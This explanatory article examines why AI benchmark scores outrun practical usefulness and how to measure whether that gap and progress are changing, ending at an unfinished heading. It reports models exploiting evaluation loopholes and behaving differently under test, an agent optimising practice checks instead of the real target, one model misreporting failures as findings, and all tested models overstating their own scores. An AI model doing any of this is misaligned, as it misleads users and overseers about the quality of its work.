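# Measuring the gap between AI benchmark scores and practical usefulness, and whether it is closing

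## What is the gap between benchmark scores and practical usefulness?

Researchers compare AI systems using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with fixed scoring rules. Practical usefulness is a looser notion. It is the extent to which people who need a piece of work accept what an AI system produces, rely on it and find it worth the cost. The gap is the difference between the two for comparable work. AI systems score far higher on benchmarks than their usefulness in ordinary jobs would suggest, and researchers disagree about what causes the gap and whether it is closing.

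Epoch AI, a research institute that studies AI progress, measures both benchmark performance and practical usefulness. Its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines results from many benchmarks into one score per model. Epoch also gives models tasks from its staff's regular work and judges the results by the standard it expects of an employee. In November 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on such tasks, including Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. None met the employee standard, not even the two with the highest ECI scores.

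OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, the day Epoch's report came out, and the company's own figures gave a different impression. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026), OpenAI put Astra 5.5 percentage points ahead of Fable 5.2 on Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of multi-step professional assignments. Both accounts can be accurate, because a model may be better than its rivals at such assignments and still produce work that an employer would send back.

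### What goes into a score

Benchmarks have steered AI research for decades. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) describes a 1987 speech-to-text benchmark from the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency on which the best AI could not beat simple statistical methods. That result helped cause a long slump in interest and funding. In 2012, a neural network won by a wide margin on ImageNet, an image classification benchmark, and funding returned.

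Many newer benchmarks test agents, which are AI models that act over many steps with tools such as a browser, a terminal or office software. The software that gives the model its tools, memory and instructions during the task is called the harness, and it can change the score a great deal. Fortune (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 63% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles, with the benchmark's standard harness and 99.9% with a particularly powerful one. The higher score reflects both the model and that harness, which people using the model at work may not have.

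Then somebody has to mark the results. Human marking is slow and expensive, so most benchmarks rely on an automatic grader, a program or AI model that scores work without a human judge. For computer code the grader usually runs a set of tests on the program. A common statistic is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts passes. If each attempt passes independently with probability p, then

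pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that succeeds on 30% of single attempts therefore scores 83% at k = 5. The higher score matters only if the user can tell which of the five programs works. Otherwise, the user's chance of picking a working program is still 30%.

Benchmark designers must also decide how much credit to give work that is nearly right. OpenAI leads Agents' Last Exam on partial credit. Harvey LAB-AA, a benchmark of legal assignments, uses a stricter main measure. A submission with one material factual error, such as an invented citation, scores zero, according to IBTimes UK. Most law firms probably hold work to the stricter standard.

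### Four quantities that people confuse

Test scores, success on real tasks, use and economic effect are different things. An AI system succeeds on a real task when a qualified person would accept the result without changes. Use is how much work people and firms give the system. Economic effect is the resulting change in time, cost or output.

AI scribes, which listen to a medical appointment and draft the doctor's note, show how widely these measures can differ. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (Lobentanzer, 2026) reviews a randomised trial at UCLA in which 238 physicians in 14 specialties worked with one of two commercial scribes or with neither. Microsoft had advertised that one of them, DAX Copilot, saved five minutes per encounter. The physicians gave only lukewarm support to the statement that the generated notes were as good as their own, which is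 a measure of success on real tasks. They used the scribes in about 30–34% of visits, and roughly 15% of those who had a scribe never tried it. Nabla, the other scribe, cut time spent in notes by 9.5%, while DAX had no statistically significant effect.

Users' impressions are not a reliable substitute for measurement. In a study of 252 physicians that Lobentanzer also covers, 86.5% believed that a scribe had reduced their documentation time, but their beliefs had no overall association with the time the researchers measured.

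To put a number on the gap one has to say which quantities go into it. The simplest formula is

gap = benchmark score − acceptance rate

where the acceptance rate is the share of outputs that a qualified person would take as they are. Epoch's October 2026 test of its own work gives an extreme reading. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, found that the leading models met 65% of the rubric items, the listed requirements for each task, while every task would have been rejected or revised had a human submitted it. That makes a gap of 65 − 0 = 65 percentage points on the very same outputs. The subtraction only works between percentages, though. GPT-6 Astra stood at 169 on the ECI in October, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, and 169 minus an acceptance rate means nothing. With an index like that, one can only ask whether it and a measure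 of usefulness rise together.

A little bookkeeping connects the acceptance rate to economic effect. Let *h* be the time a person needs to do a task alone, *c* the time spent briefing the AI system and checking its output, and *a* the acceptance rate. Assume that the person redoes rejected work from scratch. Handing over a task then saves *ah* − *c* on average. If people hand over only a share *u* of their tasks, the saving per task across all their work is

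saving = u(ah − c)

In an invented example, a task takes an hour by hand, and handing it to an AI takes 15 minutes of briefing and checking. Each handover saves an average of 24 minutes if 65% of the AI's work is accepted, but loses three minutes if only 20% is. If people hand over only 30% of their tasks, the 24-minute saving falls to about seven minutes when averaged over all tasks. The formula understates the benefit because it gives rejected drafts no value, and real drafts are often worth repairing. It still shows how an AI can get a respectable score and save no time.

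### An official statement of the problem

The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) is part of a series that governments started after the 2023 Bletchley Park summit. More than 100 experts worked on it, and it is about as close as the field has to an agreed account. It calls the abilities of current systems "jagged" because the systems answer expert-level questions in mathematics and science, yet struggle to count the objects in an image or recover from basic errors in longer tasks. A high score on difficult tasks is therefore poor evidence that a system can do easier, related ones, and most jobs involve both.

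Bengio and colleagues also report that reliable safety testing before release has become harder. Models more often distinguish tests from real deployment and exploit loopholes in evaluations. The researchers worry that tests could understate dangerous abilities and let them go unnoticed, while people who buy AI systems for office work worry that tests overstate useful ones. In both cases, test results don't carry over to actual use.

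### Explanation one: the scores mislead

One view is that the measurement is at fault. *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (Mondal and Bhardwaj, 2026) collects 28 cases from education, healthcare, software engineering and law in which good results on standard measures accompanied poor results in practice, and traces them to three failures.

Proxy displacement happens when evaluators substitute an easy measurement for what they care about without checking that the two track each other. In one case, code generators with high pass@k scores produced security vulnerabilities in nearly 40% of their solutions. The tests checked whether the code ran correctly but not whether it was safe.

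Temporal collapse is the mistake of treating performance at one moment, with the AI system at hand, as lasting ability. For example, in a trial that Lobentanzer cites, students who had used ChatGPT as a study aid scored 57.5% on a surprise test 45 days later, compared with 68.5% for those who had not.

Distributional concealment means that an average hides the groups or places where a system does badly. IBM publicised agreement as high as 96% between its Watson for Oncology system and a panel of cancer specialists, for lung cancer. A Korean study of colon cancer, again in Lobentanzer, found strict agreement of 48.9%, and only about 20% for patients aged 70 and over. (The cancers differ, and so do the definitions of agreement, so one should not subtract one figure from the other.)

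Mondal and Bhardwaj want evaluators to measure utility instead, which they define as the change in a person's capability:

U = C_after − C_before

Here C is a list of indicators, such as decision quality, retention and safety, for a particular person, goal and setting. It remains a list because a single weighted total would bring back the concealment that the list is meant to avoid. C_before can be what the person could do before ever using the system, or what the same person can do without it at the same moment. The choice of comparison can affect the result. For example, a student may do better with a study aid than without it that afternoon, but remember less six weeks later than they would have without it.

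This definition suits education and medicine better than it suits delegated work. A firm that hands its invoices to an agent wants correct invoices and may not mind whether its clerk has learned anything, so the acceptance rate is closer to what the firm needs to know. The 28 cases offered as evidence are all documented problems, so they can't show how often a high score comes with poor results. Several also concern systems that are not generative AI, such as COMPAS, which scores defendants' risk of reoffending, and a model that predicts sepsis in hospital patients.

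Other critics put more weight on how developers use the tests. Hong and colleagues observe that developers sometimes train AI systems specifically to do well on a benchmark, and that benchmarks favour work that is easy to grade. They add that benchmark designers often design tests to distinguish new models from older ones, which doesn't necessarily show how a model compares with a competent person. The computer scientist Moritz Hardt, who has written a book on benchmarks, considers them fundamentally broken but fixable, according to Quanta Magazine. He has also studied why they have driven progress despite their flaws.

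There is evidence against the strong version of this view, that scores mostly reflect cramming. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) reports that models have improved on puzzles from a game Epoch has never disclosed, so developers are unlikely to have trained on them. It also reports that scores on different benchmarks rise together, even across unrelated subjects. Epoch leaves open whether this reflects some general ability or companies buying training data for every subject at once.

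If misleading scores are the main cause of the gap, scores should drop when testers use new tasks of the same kind that no developer has seen, or when a qualified person replaces the automatic grader. The acceptance rate in real work should not change. Better tests would then close most of the gap by lowering scores, without making the models more useful in practice.

### Explanation two: the systems lack abilities that jobs require

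It may also be that the scores are accurate but the tests leave out the hard part. Researchers at Epoch AI have argued this repeatedly. In February 2026, two of them, Florian Brand and Greg Burnham, examined benchmarks meant to track economic value. They expected progress on these benchmarks to go along with economic usefulness, but judged the tasks too self-contained to indicate full automation. In a benchmark, someone has already gathered the files, written the request and decided what a good answer looks like, which is often most of the work in a job.

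Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* illustrates the gap through researcher Anson Ho's attempts to automate his own tasks. Ho counted a task as completed only if he would want to use the product in practice. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote an article from data he supplied. It looked all right on the surface but had enough problems with style, accuracy and other things that he would rather have rewritten it from scratch. He also asked an AI browser to move an article from Google Docs to Epoch's website and newsletter, but it had trouble with the footnotes. He estimated a 10% chance that AI could do this second task by the end of 2026 and a 50% chance by mid-2028.

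Stronger models still make mistakes of judgment. Hong and colleagues describe a pilot experiment in which GPT-6 Astra set the limit on output length so low that 22% of the runs could not return any answer. Astra then presented these failures as a key finding about the models under study. Its work after the first bad decision may have been competent, but the conclusion was worthless, and it took someone who understood the experiment to see why.

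Users' impressions are limited evidence, but they point the same way. Ethan Mollick, in One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, found Fable 5.2 expert at a wide range of computer tasks but well behind people on parts of many of them. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, wrote that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but has great trouble working out what the user wanted. He also thought it very good at producing what an AI grader would rate highly. If so, a grader that also has poor judgment could give it misleadingly high scores.

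Coding trials offer some firmer support. In one that Lobentanzer reviews, developers with GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, finished a small self-contained program 56% faster than those without it. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, ran a trial in which 16 experienced developers completed 246 real tasks in large code collections they knew well. They expected AI tools to cut their time by 24%, but the tools increased it by 19%. Lobentanzer attributes the slowdown to reviewing, debugging and integrating the generated code, which means a large *c*. The trials differed in participants and tools as well as tasks, so this evidence is suggestive at best. The METR trial also used tools from early 2025.

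If missing abilities are the main cause of the gap, scores should hold up on fresh tasks of the same tidy kind and fall on messy ones. The measures to watch are the acceptance rate on whole projects and the human minutes spent on each accepted result. New models should improve both, probably on well-defined work first. The benefits may also come in jumps. Hong and colleagues expect people to hand a task over once output reaches the required quality, and Epoch has already partly handed over making basic charts. Much of the benefit could therefore come from the last 10% of a rubric, even if going from 65% to 90% changed very little.

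The two explanations overlap more than their supporters tend to admit. A test that leaves out gathering context measures the wrong thing, but this matters only because the systems are bad at gathering context. If they became good at it, the same test would be a fair guide to their usefulness.

### Explanation three: people and firms are slow to adopt

AI systems may already be good enough for much more work than they are used for. If so, the delay comes from diffusion, the spread of a technology through firms and households, which takes new procedures, training and a good deal of persuasion. Epoch AI reports from its polling that people who use AI at work still mostly use it for only part of a task.

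Whether adoption is slow depends on how it is measured. Bengio and colleagues say that AI has spread faster than the personal computer did, with at least 700 million people using leading systems every week. But the number of users can be a poor guide to how much work they do with AI. Lobentanzer describes an eight-week study of Abridge, another medical scribe, in which the share of physicians using it rose from 15% to 50%, while the share of notes it produced rose only from 5% to 15%.

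When physicians use a scribe in only some visits, the average across all visits can understate a substantial benefit. In the UCLA trial, Nabla cut time in notes by 9.5% across all visits, including the many in which physicians didn't use it. If those visits saw no saving, and if the usage figure of 30–34% holds for Nabla, the cut in visits with the scribe was about 28–32%. This calculation is rough because the trial's own estimate ranged from 1.8% to 17.2%, and physicians presumably chose visits where they expected the scribe to help.

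On the slow-adoption account, the physicians used the tool so little because of habit and its awkward fit with existing software. They also met occasional clinically significant errors, and a doctor who has caught a few of those has a good reason to go back to typing. Lobentanzer treats the awkward fit and the burden of checking as separate causes that make each other worse. He also notes that usage in the UCLA trial stayed low over the whole study period, so the physicians didn't simply need a few weeks to get used to the tool. Low *u* may partly result from low *a* and high *c*.

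Researchers can tell whether organisations or model abilities are the bottleneck by holding the model fixed. If organisations are the bottleneck, people who have had the same model for a year should keep handing over a larger share of their work, and firms with the same model should differ widely in how much they benefit. If abilities are the bottleneck, use should stay flat between releases and jump when a better model comes out. Slow adoption can be the main cause only where qualified people would already accept most of the output, so acceptance rates matter too.

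We can't tell which of the three explanations is right from a productivity figure alone, because a low *a*, a high *c* and a low *u* all shrink the same product. If next year's statistics showed no effect of AI on output, the cause could be inflated scores, agents that can't gather context, or offices that haven't changed their routines. If scores also held up on hidden tests but specialists still rejected most of the AI's work on real projects, the most likely cause would be missing abilities. If specialists accepted most of that work but use was still growing slowly, the cause would more likely be firms' routines.

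## How can one tell whether progress is speeding up and the gap is closing?

All three explanations predict changes over time, and people often test such predictions by looking at a chart and deciding whether the line is steep. It helps to be more careful. For a measured quantity y, such as a benchmark score or an acceptance rate, the speed between two dates is

speed = (y₂ − y₁) / (t₂ − t₁)

and a simple measure of acceleration compares two speeds:

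acceleration ratio = later speed / earlier speed

A ratio above 1 means that the quantity is rising faster than before.

Unfortunately, the answer depends on the scale. Take an invented benchmark on which the best model scores 60%, 80% and 90% in three successive years. In percentage points the yearly gain falls from 20 to 10, so progress has halved. But the share of tasks the model fails goes from 40% to 20% to 10%. It halves every year, which looks perfectly steady. A statistician might prefer log-odds,

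log-odds(p) = ln(p / (1 − p))

which stretch the scale near 0% and 100%. The three scores become 0.41, 1.39 and 2.20. The gains are then 0.98 and 0.81, an acceleration ratio of 0.83, or a mild slowdown. None of these is a mistake. A firm that pays someone to repair every failure will care about failures, while one that counts finished tasks will care about points.

For quantities with no upper limit, people usually quote a doubling time:

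doubling time = (t₂ − t₁) × ln 2 / ln(y₂ / y₁)

Something that doubles every six months grows by a larger amount each time, so it curves upward on an ordinary axis but follows a straight line on a logarithmic one. Two people can look at the same data and disagree about whether AI is accelerating just because they are using different axes. If progress is measured by doubling time, acceleration means the doubling time is getting shorter.

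### Do benchmark scores have a unit?

Benchmark scores may show only the order of the models, not how far apart they are in ability. If one model gets 50% and another 40%, the first is probably better at that kind of task, but the size of the gap depends on which questions the designers included. Suppose most of the questions are about equally hard and a few are much harder. If models improved at a constant pace, their scores would jump once they could answer the typical questions, and then progress would appear to stall. With a different mix of questions, the same models would produce a different curve.

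Test scores also level off as models approach the highest score a test allows. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives the history of MMLU, a general-knowledge test from 2020. GPT-3 scored 43.9% on it, GPT-4 scored 86.4% and GPT-4.1, in 2025, scored 90.2%. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so no model can legitimately score much above 93%. The recent flattening of MMLU scores is therefore due to the test's limit and is not evidence of a slowdown in AI.

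Taken to its conclusion, this argument implies that "AI ability is speeding up" has no definite meaning, because one can stretch the scale to make any rising curve appear to speed up or slow down. There are two serious attempts to get around this problem. Epoch AI builds a unit from many benchmarks, and METR measures ability in units of time.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The method behind the ECI comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*. They assume that each model has a single capability C, and that each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α, which says how quickly scores rise once models come within reach of it. The expected score is then

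score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. With α = 1, a model one unit above the difficulty scores 73%, two units above 88%, and three units above 95%. Going from 73% to 88% therefore takes the same gain in capability as going from 88% to 95%.

A computer searches for the values of C, D and α that together best reproduce all the known scores, which in the original paper covered around 40 benchmarks and 200 models. Two models with no benchmark in common can still be compared if other models' scores link their benchmarks. For example, mid-level models scored on both an old, easy benchmark that separates weak models and a new one that separates strong models allow all of them to be placed on the same scale.

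The units are arbitrary. Epoch AI sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150, and it scores only models with at least four benchmark results. It considers only the differences between scores meaningful. In theory, a ten-point gain should be equally impressive anywhere on the scale.

That last claim rests on the S-shaped curve in the formula, an assumption that the scores can't confirm. A differently shaped curve could fit them about as well and keep nearly the same order of models, while changing the distances between them. The distances also depend on the choice of benchmarks. If designers respond to models that are good at mathematics and code by writing more tests of mathematics and code, the index will give more weight to what the newest models do best, and those models will seem to pull away faster. The ECI is therefore most trustworthy for comparing speeds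 over a period in which the mix of tests stayed much the same.

### METR's time horizon

METR's approach starts with people. As Lee describes it, METR hired programmers and timed them on tasks that take anywhere from a few seconds to about 30 hours. One of the longer ones, which involves speeding up a program that tests trading strategies, takes about eight hours. METR then has each AI model attempt the tasks and fits a curve for its chance of success on a task that takes a person time t:

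P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here β describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the 50% time horizon, because a task with t = h gives a probability of one half. The same curve also gives the 80% horizon, which is shorter. For a hypothetical model with h = 4 hours and β = 0.7, the formula gives an 80% chance of success on a one-hour task, 67% on a two-hour task and 33% on an eight-hour task. The horizon thus measures task difficulty, not how long the AI runs.

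METR's time horizons are measured in hours, which makes them easier to compare across years than percentage scores on a particular set of questions. The length of each horizon depends on whom METR hires. If its programmers had all been twice as fast, every horizon would be half as long but the doubling time would be unchanged, so the trend is more robust than any single value.

Hours are still a strange unit of ability. METR estimated the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, at about 12 hours, which Lee notes is twice its estimate for GPT-5.2 from two months earlier. Measured in hours, AI progressed as much in those two months as in its entire previous history, which hardly anyone believes. The natural alternative is to count doublings, but then steady exponential growth in the horizon means that progress is steady, not speeding up.

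This also explains why the ECI rises in a straight line while METR's chart curves steeply upward. When Epoch AI launched the index, it found that a gain of five ECI points roughly corresponded to one doubling of the time horizon. At the recent pace of 14 points a year, the time horizon would double every 130 days. METR's own estimate for the period since 2023 is 131 days. The two measures show much the same trend on different scales, though the agreement is partly built in because the conversion came from comparing them.

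### What the trends show

Progress on both measures sped up in 2024. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that growth in the best ECI score accelerated by 90% in April of that year, and growth in METR's horizon by 40% in October. Reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer, arrived at roughly the same time. The size of the speed-up seems to depend on how one divides the data. A separate Epoch AI analysis, which compares kinds of model instead of periods, finds gains of 14 points a year for the best reasoning models since September 2024 and 6 for the best non-reasoning ones.

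Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) used a more demanding test, fitting eight curves to the early part of each series and checking how well each predicted the following months. The curves ranged from a straight line to one that reaches infinity on a particular date. For the ECI, the logarithm of METR's horizon and an index of mathematics tests, two straight lines described the data best, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Several upward-bending curves did nearly as well on individual measures, so the data don't settle whether progress sped up once or keeps accelerating.

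The fourth measure, from a coding benchmark called WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration. Models get five attempts there and no outside tools, and Epoch suspects that developers have trained less for such conditions. WeirdML V2 also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a change would have been hard to spot. The three measures that did show acceleration consist mainly of programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer and developers can train against the check. This is a bad sign for closing the gap, because the evidence of acceleration is strongest in the work that is easiest to test.

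METR's measured rate of progress depends heavily on the starting date. Its January 2026 update, *Time Horizon 1.1*, gives a doubling time of 196 days for the series since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024, or growth of about 3.6, 7 and 17 times a year. Steady exponential growth would give the same doubling time for all three periods, so there was some speed-up. Its size is less clear, because the 89-day figure uses the fewest models and relies on the ones METR can measure least well. The essay *METR Time Horizons* puts recent growth at ten times a year, but suggests that temporary factors may have contributed, such as letting models do more computation per task.

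In March METR corrected its modelling, which lowered the estimates for recent models by up to 20%. On a logarithmic scale, a 20% drop is only about a third of a doubling. If the correction affected only the end of a two-year series, it would lengthen an 89-day doubling time to about 93 days.

The limited supply of hard tasks is a much bigger problem. METR needs tasks that a model fails to find the limit of its ability, and Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest METR had. Lee reports that the confidence interval for Opus 4.6's horizon ran from 5 to 66 hours. That spans 3.7 doublings, or 16 months of progress at one doubling every 131 days. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing one task could move the estimate to something like eight or 20 hours. Todd observes in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Opus 4.6 was only slightly above METR's trend for the 50%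 horizon, well within the interval, and on trend at 80%.

By April the leading estimate was roughly 17 hours, according to Globaia, a website that charts public data on AI. METR regards anything above 16 hours as unreliable with its present tasks, and longer tasks are expensive to time. METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour, so timing one person on a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000, and Lee doubts that many experienced programmers would take weeks off to do it. For now, the time horizon tracks progress well up to early 2026 but is poorly suited to detecting acceleration after that.

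### Is the pace changing again?

The ECI has no such ceiling as long as Epoch keeps adding harder benchmarks. Globaia, using Epoch's data, gives Claude Fable 5.2 a score of 174 in November 2026. Mantell and Stewart had put GPT-6 Astra at 169 in October. A straight line through the 13 reasoning models that set records in Epoch AI's table, from o1-mini in September 2024 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, reaches about 168 when extended to mid-November. Fable 5.2 would be six points above that line, or about five months ahead of the trend. The 13 earlier models all fall within about two points of the line.

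It is too early to call this a new trend. Epoch refits the entire index when it adds models and benchmarks, which changes old scores. GPT-4 scores 126 in the table of the 13 record-setters but 122 in Globaia's newer data. A refit that lowered GPT-4's score by four points could easily have raised those of the newest models, so one would have to redraw the line with scores from the same edition. Each model's score is also considerably uncertain. Epoch's 90% interval for Claude Fable 5 ran from 159 to 166.

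The next few model releases should help show whether progress is speeding up. In simulations, Ho and colleagues could reliably detect a doubling of the pace within two to three months, but that may be optimistic for real data. Starting from 174, the top score would reach about 178 after three months at 14 points a year, or 181 at 28 points a year. That difference is about as large as the uncertainty in a single model's score.

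The strongest claim of a recent acceleration comes from METR, which spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and published its findings on 5 November. Its main finding, quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, is that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models have grown at 1.9 times the earlier rate since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. According to Globaia, the rate rose from about 15 to about 29 points per year. These points are on Anthropic's own version of the ECI, which includes internal benchmarks, as the reference page *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains, so they shouldn't be compared with Epoch's scores.

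The 1.9 ratio is uncertain. It fell to 1.4 when METR added other companies' models. Anthropic may have been behind in 2025, in which case some of its speed was catching up and 1.4 is closer to the truth. But other companies may have tuned their earlier models more closely to these benchmarks, which would make 1.4 too low. METR's overall estimate is that the pace doubled, but Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR thinks the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3. METR adds that growth before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later growth look faster by comparison.

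Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the deletions, saying the details could show others how to go faster. The unreleased models also matter a good deal. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz concedes that the public models alone could fit a single jump at Claude Mythos and an otherwise steady pace. Including the internal models raised the estimate from 1.7 to 1.9, and he thinks they rule out that explanation.

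Even if METR is right about the pace, its finding covers well-specified, easily checked tasks, so it is evidence about the first half of the gap. If performance on messier work has improved at its old rate while these scores rose twice as fast, the gap has grown.

### Faster than whom expected?

People often say that AI is advancing "faster than expected" without saying who expected what. One can test this claim against a forecast written in advance. The forecast should name the measure, the date and a range of outcomes, so that one can later see where in the range the result fell.

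In August 2026, even the most bullish author at the AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, gave less than a 4% chance to a pace as fast as METR's findings implied in November, Globaia reports. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, according to Mowshowitz, who adds that METR's own team hadn't expected substantial acceleration either. These people follow AI for a living and have strong reasons to forecast it accurately, so their surprise is some evidence that progress is speeding up. The Forecasting Research Institute's June 2026 survey of experts and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) is another source of forecasts to compare with results, including for METR's 80% time horizon.

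Progress can beat forecasts without accelerating, as when forecasters expect a horizon of eight hours and it reaches 16, exactly on its existing trend. Forecasters who are consistently too cautious will be surprised every year. It is safer to compare results with two baselines, the experts' median forecast and an extension of the existing trend. A result well above both is much better evidence of acceleration than a result above only one.

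The same method would work for the gap if forecasters predicted both a test score and an acceptance rate for the same kind of work. If the score is higher than predicted and the acceptance rate isn't, the gap is wider than they expected, regardless of whether progress on either measure sped up or slowed down.

### Four ways to measure the gap

The invented benchmark from earlier can now have a second series. As the scores go from 60% to 80% to 90%, suppose that qualified people accept 20%, 35% and 50% of the outputs. The simplest measure of the gap is still the difference, score minus acceptance. There are at least three others:

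ratio = acceptance / score

log-odds difference = log-odds(score) − log-odds(acceptance)

lag = today's date − the date when the score first reached today's acceptance rate

The lag needs some earlier history, so suppose that the score had also been rising by 20 points a year before the first reading.

| Invented example | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Is the gap closing? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test score | 60% | 80% | 90% | |
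| Acceptance rate | 20% | 35% | 50% | |
| Difference | 40 points | 45 points | 40 points | No overall change |
| Ratio | 0.33 | 0.44 | 0.56 | Yes |
| Log-odds difference | 1.79 | 2.01 | 2.20 | No, it is widening |
| Lag | 24 months | 27 months | 30 months | No, it is widening |

An optimist and a pessimist could each publish a correct chart from these numbers, so it is better to choose the measure to fit the question, preferably before the data come in.

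The ratio is the most useful measure for someone who sees only test results. If every acceptable output also passes the test, the ratio is the chance that a passing output is acceptable. In the example, it rises from one in three to more than one in two, a clear improvement for the user. Under the same assumption, the difference is the share of all outputs that pass the test but aren't good enough. These are the dangerous outputs, and their share is the same in year 3 as in year 1.

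The log-odds difference compares the odds of passing the test with the odds of acceptance. The odds of passing are six times the odds of acceptance in year 1 and nine times in year 3. This measure is useful for comparing easy and hard work, where equal differences in percentage points can mean quite different things. It is unreliable near the top of a test, where a few faulty questions can change it a lot.

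Stretching or squeezing the scale in the same way for both series doesn't change the dates on which they pass a given level, so the objection that scores have no unit largely doesn't apply to the lag. The score and the acceptance rate must still refer to comparable tasks. The lag shrinks only if acceptance rises faster now than the score did when it was at the same level. In the example, acceptance gains 15 points a year over a range where the score once gained 20, so the lag grows by a quarter of a year every year. Measuring the lag requires old test results, which often don't exist for the tasks people care about.

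One can instead measure how many points the acceptance rate rises with each ten-point gain on the ECI or each doubling of the time horizon, and check whether that number is increasing.

The gap can also seem to close when models approach the highest score a test allows. Suppose that in year 4 the score rises only to 92%, because most of the remaining questions are faulty, and acceptance reaches 60%. The gap shrinks from 40 points to 32 because the score had little room to rise, even though acceptance gained only ten points, down from 15 in each earlier year. A harder test solves this, but switching tests creates a series break, meaning that earlier and later scores can't be compared unless someone also runs the older models on the new test.

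Small samples may be the most common problem. In the example, the difference narrows by five points between years 2 and 3. If researchers used 100 tasks a year for each series, drawn independently, the standard error on that change would be about 8.5 points, so the narrowing could easily be chance. They would need nearly 1,200 tasks a year per series to bring the standard error down to 2.5 points. Grading the same outputs both ways would reduce that number, because an output that a qualified person accepts will usually also pass the test.

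## How much of a score survives hidden tests and a different setup?

The quickest way to find out whether a score is misleading is to change the conditions and measure again. A tester can give the same model new tasks of the same kind, grade its work with checks it hasn't seen, or run it in a different harness. The indicator is

drop = original score − score under the new conditions

A model whose score falls from 80% to 60% loses 20 points and keeps three-quarters of its original score. Evaluators should change only one condition at a time, or they can't tell which change caused the drop.

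If the drop in scores on hidden tests shrank from one generation of models to the next, published scores would be a better guide to how models do on similar work they haven't seen. That would weaken the explanation that misleading scores cause the gap. It wouldn't show that people would accept more of the models' work, because clients also have unwritten requirements that hidden tests don't cover. The drop can also shrink without the models improving, since a model that fails everything has no drop, and designers can reduce the drop by making the practice cases more like the hidden ones.

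### OWE-Bench

Cole, Dimakis and colleagues (November 2026) built *OWE-Bench* at Mercor, a company that recruits experts to help train and test AI. The benchmark has 26 engineering tasks, such as designing an electric aircraft, speeding up a database and working out where a series of earthquakes happened. An agent gets 4 to 18 hours per task and some practice cases, but it can't see the cases that decide its score.

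There is no pass mark, since most engineering work could be a little faster or cheaper. If r is the agent's result, b the result of the starting solution and c an estimate of the best attainable result, then

score = (r − b) / (c − b)

with anything below 0 or above 1 cut off. A score of 50% means that the agent got halfway from the starting solution to the estimated ceiling. Fourteen models made eight attempts at each task. Claude Fable 5.2 came first with 54.6%, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 44.2%.

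For 21 of the tasks, Cole and colleagues could also grade the finished work on the practice cases, using the same formula. Those scores were 18 points higher on average, with a 95% confidence interval of 16 to 19. Graded on the practice cases, the three strongest models would have scored 64% instead of 48%.

Scores dropped by 10.6 points where the hidden cases were similar to the practice cases, and by 23.8 points where they differed by design. Much of the larger drop came from two tasks that required models to work on new machines or in new regions. Scores on those tasks fell by about 70 points. Without them, the overall drop was 12 points.

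The average drop of 10.6 points is the best estimate of plain overfitting, meaning that a solution fits the practice cases too closely. But the drop was at most 3.1 points on five of the nine tasks concerned, so it must have averaged at least 20 on the other four. Software did badly, with one attempt in seven passing every practice check but scoring zero on the hidden cases. In one task, GPT-6.1 Sol had to speed up MicroPython, a compact version of the Python programming language, but sped up the practice programs instead.

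After each run, the researchers gave the model a log of its work and asked it to forecast its score on the hidden tests. All 14 models forecast too high a score, by 21 points on average. They predicted a drop of 5.5 points, and their 80% intervals contained the true score only 55% of the time.

Practice scores were much better for identifying a model's best solution. Picking the attempt with the highest practice score captured about half the improvement of a perfect choice. Practice scores also ranked the 14 models in nearly the same order as hidden scores did, with a rank correlation of 0.96. The main exception was Gemini 4 Argon, which scored 35 points lower on the hidden tests and ranked eighth there, compared with fifth on practice scores.

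More checking by the agents didn't help. The researchers gave new runs another hour with finished solutions, and told some to keep a change only if it improved the score on the practice cases. Those runs left the solution unchanged more often, but their scores on the hidden tests were no higher. So a user can't save much checking time by asking the agent whether the work is ready.

OWE-Bench is weak evidence of how often agents fail in ordinary engineering, because Cole and colleagues rejected tasks that leading models already did well. It is also only one measurement. They have released the tasks with a marker that lets developers filter them out of training data, but a later model with a smaller drop in score may still have trained on them.

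### When the tests are wrong

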